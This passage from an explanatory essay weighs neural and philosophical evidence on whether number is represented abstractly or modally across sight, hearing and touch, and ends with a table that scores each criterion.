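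Hofstetter, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Topographic maps representing haptic numerosity reveals distinct sensory representations in supramodal networks*, had tested touch in the same way. Seven participants felt between one and seven small spheres that an experimenter placed in their right hand, without having to judge the number. The researchers found six maps of felt number in each hemisphere, in much the same parts of the brain as the maps for seen number. In six participants whom they also scanned while showing them dots, the maps for touch and sight overlapped by an average of 34%.

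Within the shared area, a patch's preferred number for touch was only weakly related to its preferred number for sight. This relation was significantly weaker than the one between two sessions with dots, or between two sets of spheres that differed in size, so measurement noise can't fully explain the mismatch. Hofstetter and colleagues conclude that touch and sight use distinct neural populations within a common network. They suggest that these populations are close enough to interact without translating number into a common code. Such interaction could also explain why adaptation carries over from one sense to another.

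### Why monkeys and people might differ

The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, since most of Nieder's tuned cells also responded to number in either sight or hearing, but not both. That would not explain why people showed no tuning to the number of sounds in the parietal lobe, when VIP in monkeys had nearly as many cells tuned to the number of sounds as to the number of dots.

One possible reason is that Nieder's monkeys had learned over many months to treat sounds and dots as equivalent, while the people in the imaging experiments had no such training. The people already knew that three beeps and three dots are both three, so a lack of knowledge can't be the explanation. But the monkeys' practice may have recruited cells for a comparison they had to make thousands of times.

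Task differences seem at least as important. The monkeys had to remember the number and compare it across the senses to earn a reward, whereas the people could ignore number. *Combined Auditory, Tactile, and Visual fMRI Reveals Sensory-Biased and Supramodal Working Memory* (2025) reports that parts of human frontal cortex are active during memory tasks for sight, hearing and touch, while others favour one sense. Passive listening might not engage the regions that serve all three. Scanning people while they do the monkeys' task would test this directly.

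Timing may matter too, because the participants saw all the dots at once but heard the beeps one after another. According to *A shared numerical representation for action and perception*, an earlier study of monkeys found separate parietal cells for simultaneous and successive items, and a third group that responded to both. Jeong's separate maps could therefore partly reflect the difference between space and time. The results for touch fit this suggestion, since the spheres in the hand were all present at once and their maps overlapped with those for dots. Testing sequences of flashes would help to separate the effect of timing from that of the sense used.

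Another problem is that each beep and the silence after it took 100 milliseconds, so three beeps lasted 300 milliseconds and five lasted 500. An area that responded to duration would therefore have looked tuned to number. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet checked whether the responses to heard number survive changes in rate and duration. Nieder's recordings controlled for this.

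The limited resolution of fMRI is a less obvious explanation. Jeong's voxels measured 1.75 millimetres on each side, so at about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, each contained some 86,000 neurons. Averaging over so many cells usually makes separate populations look shared, the opposite of what the researchers found. But it can also hide tuning if cells with different preferences are mixed together. If a voxel contained equal numbers of cells preferring one, two, three and four sounds, its total response would hardly vary with number. Supramodal cells could be common in human parietal or prefrontal cortex and still go undetected by fMRI if they aren't arranged in a map.

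### Is the representation of number abstract?

In 2009, before the human maps were made, Roi Cohen Kadosh and Vincent Walsh challenged the common view that the brain represents number abstractly. They called a representation abstract if the neurons that code a quantity are insensitive to the form in which it is presented, such as digits, words, dots or sounds. They argued that number is primarily non-abstract, and that different populations of neurons in the parietal lobes code quantities presented in different forms. Much of the evidence for abstract representation consisted of failures to find a difference between forms, which could mean that the methods weren't sensitive enough.

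An early imaging experiment shows why their objection matters. Eger and colleagues found that the intraparietal sulcus was the only region that responded more to numerals than to letters or colours, whether people saw or heard them. Participants were looking or listening for other items, so the result didn't come from choosing a response. But as Nieder notes, one can't tell from the signal whether the region contained supramodal cells or a mixture of visual and auditory ones.

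Stanislas Dehaene replied that the evidence for a shared representation goes beyond a lack of differences. A number that appears too briefly for people to notice can still affect how quickly they respond to the next number, even when they perceive the next one through another sense. He accepted that a number's form can affect how quickly and precisely people access its meaning, but thought that the different forms lead to one representation of quantity.

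The later recordings partly support both sides. Nieder's 25 prefrontal cells are hard to reconcile with the claim that no neurons code number across the senses, but they are compatible with the claim that number is *primarily* non-abstract, since most of the tuned cells responded to number in only one sense. The human maps favour Cohen Kadosh and Walsh more clearly, at least for people who aren't using the numbers for a task. A shared representation may appear only when a task requires one, as Hofstetter and colleagues also suggest in discussing the monkeys' training.

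Even if Dehaene is entirely right, the format of number representations remains unsettled. By Cohen Kadosh and Walsh's definition, a representation that is the same for dots and sounds is abstract, but it could still be multimodal. The philosopher Max Jones defends this possibility. He thinks the approximate number system is a specialised perceptual system that detects how many things there are. The system follows Weber's law, which is typical of perception, and cells tuned to a number resemble the visual cells that detect edges or faces. An amodal theorist can object that a system with input from several senses isn't perceptual, but this assumes that perception can't be multimodal, which is part of what is in dispute.

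Machery objected that the modal theory becomes less simple if it includes multimodal systems that mimic amodal ones. Raia answers that a multimodal system needs no more assumptions than an amodal one, so simplicity favours neither. Raia also mentions evidence that arithmetic activates brain areas involved in finger movements even when the fingers are still, as if people were simulating counting on them. This fits the modal account, though the activity might accompany the calculation without contributing to it.

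Haimovici showed that number can count as modal or amodal depending on the criterion. It is amodal by the test of several inputs, because people estimate the number of sounds and objects about equally well. It seems modal by the test of resemblance, because the leading models represent number by a quantity that grows with it. In one model, each item adds a pulse of energy to a store. In another, each item activates about the same number of neurons, and further cells add up the activity. The result of the location test depends on whether number has its own perceptual system, and Haimovici thinks this depends partly on whether other quantities, such as size or duration, share its code.

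Raia proposes judging how far the number system has the typical features of each kind of representation, instead of classifying it as one or the other. The system follows Weber's law, which suggests perception, and it combines input from different senses without delay, which suggests an amodal system. This approach describes the mixed evidence well, but it depends on choosing the right features. Weber's law is a doubtful choice, because an amodal store whose errors grew in proportion to the number would follow it too. Raia also admits that we would first need an agreed definition of "perceptual", so the graded approach still faces the difficulty it was supposed to avoid.

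### Each criterion applied to number

Of the criteria, generalisation has the largest gap in evidence. Neither Nieder nor the two imaging teams trained a decoder on one sense and tested it on another. In *Neural evidence for modality-independent storage in working memory*, Suplica, Jones and colleagues (2025) used electrical activity on the scalp to decode how many items people were holding in memory. They found some signals that generalised across the senses and others specific to each sense. But the number of items a person is remembering is different from the number they see or hear.

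The evidence on stability is also incomplete. According to Nieder, training monkeys to distinguish numbers makes prefrontal cells more selective but doesn't change the kind of code they use. Viswanathan and Nieder (2015), in *Differential Impact of Behavioral Relevance on Quantity Coding*, conclude that the brain treats number as a natural category whether or not it matters for behaviour. Both results concern number presented visually, so they don't show whether a cell keeps its responses to sounds.

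| Criterion | Evidence on number | Verdict | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Tuned cells in parietal and prefrontal cortex; human maps for heard number in superior temporal and premotor cortex | Undecided for the monkey cells, and modal at most for some of the human maps | An agreed boundary for the perceptual systems |
| Resemblance | Some cells' rates change steadily with number; tuned cells respond similarly to neighbouring numbers | Modal if an orderly code is enough | Whether the code resembles the sensory states that produced it |
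| Several senses | 25 of 232 prefrontal cells and 6 of 200 VIP cells tuned to both dots and sounds; Jeong and colleagues found no region tuned to both | Amodal for a minority of monkey cells, modal for most | Single-cell recordings from people who see and hear numbers |
| Stability | Tuning to seen number exists before training and becomes sharper with it | Probably unimodal for most tuned cells and multimodal for cells tuned in both senses | The same cells in several tasks, with both dots and sounds |
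| Generalisation | Preferred numbers partly agree across senses in prefrontal cortex; weak agreement between touch and sight in human maps | Supramodal in part, which leaves the format open | A decoder trained on seen number and tested on heard number in the same cells or maps |
| Demand served | Peaked tuning in a matching task, steadily changing rates in a comparison task | Amodal if matching and comparing are not specifically perceptual | Monkeys that do both tasks with identical stimuli |
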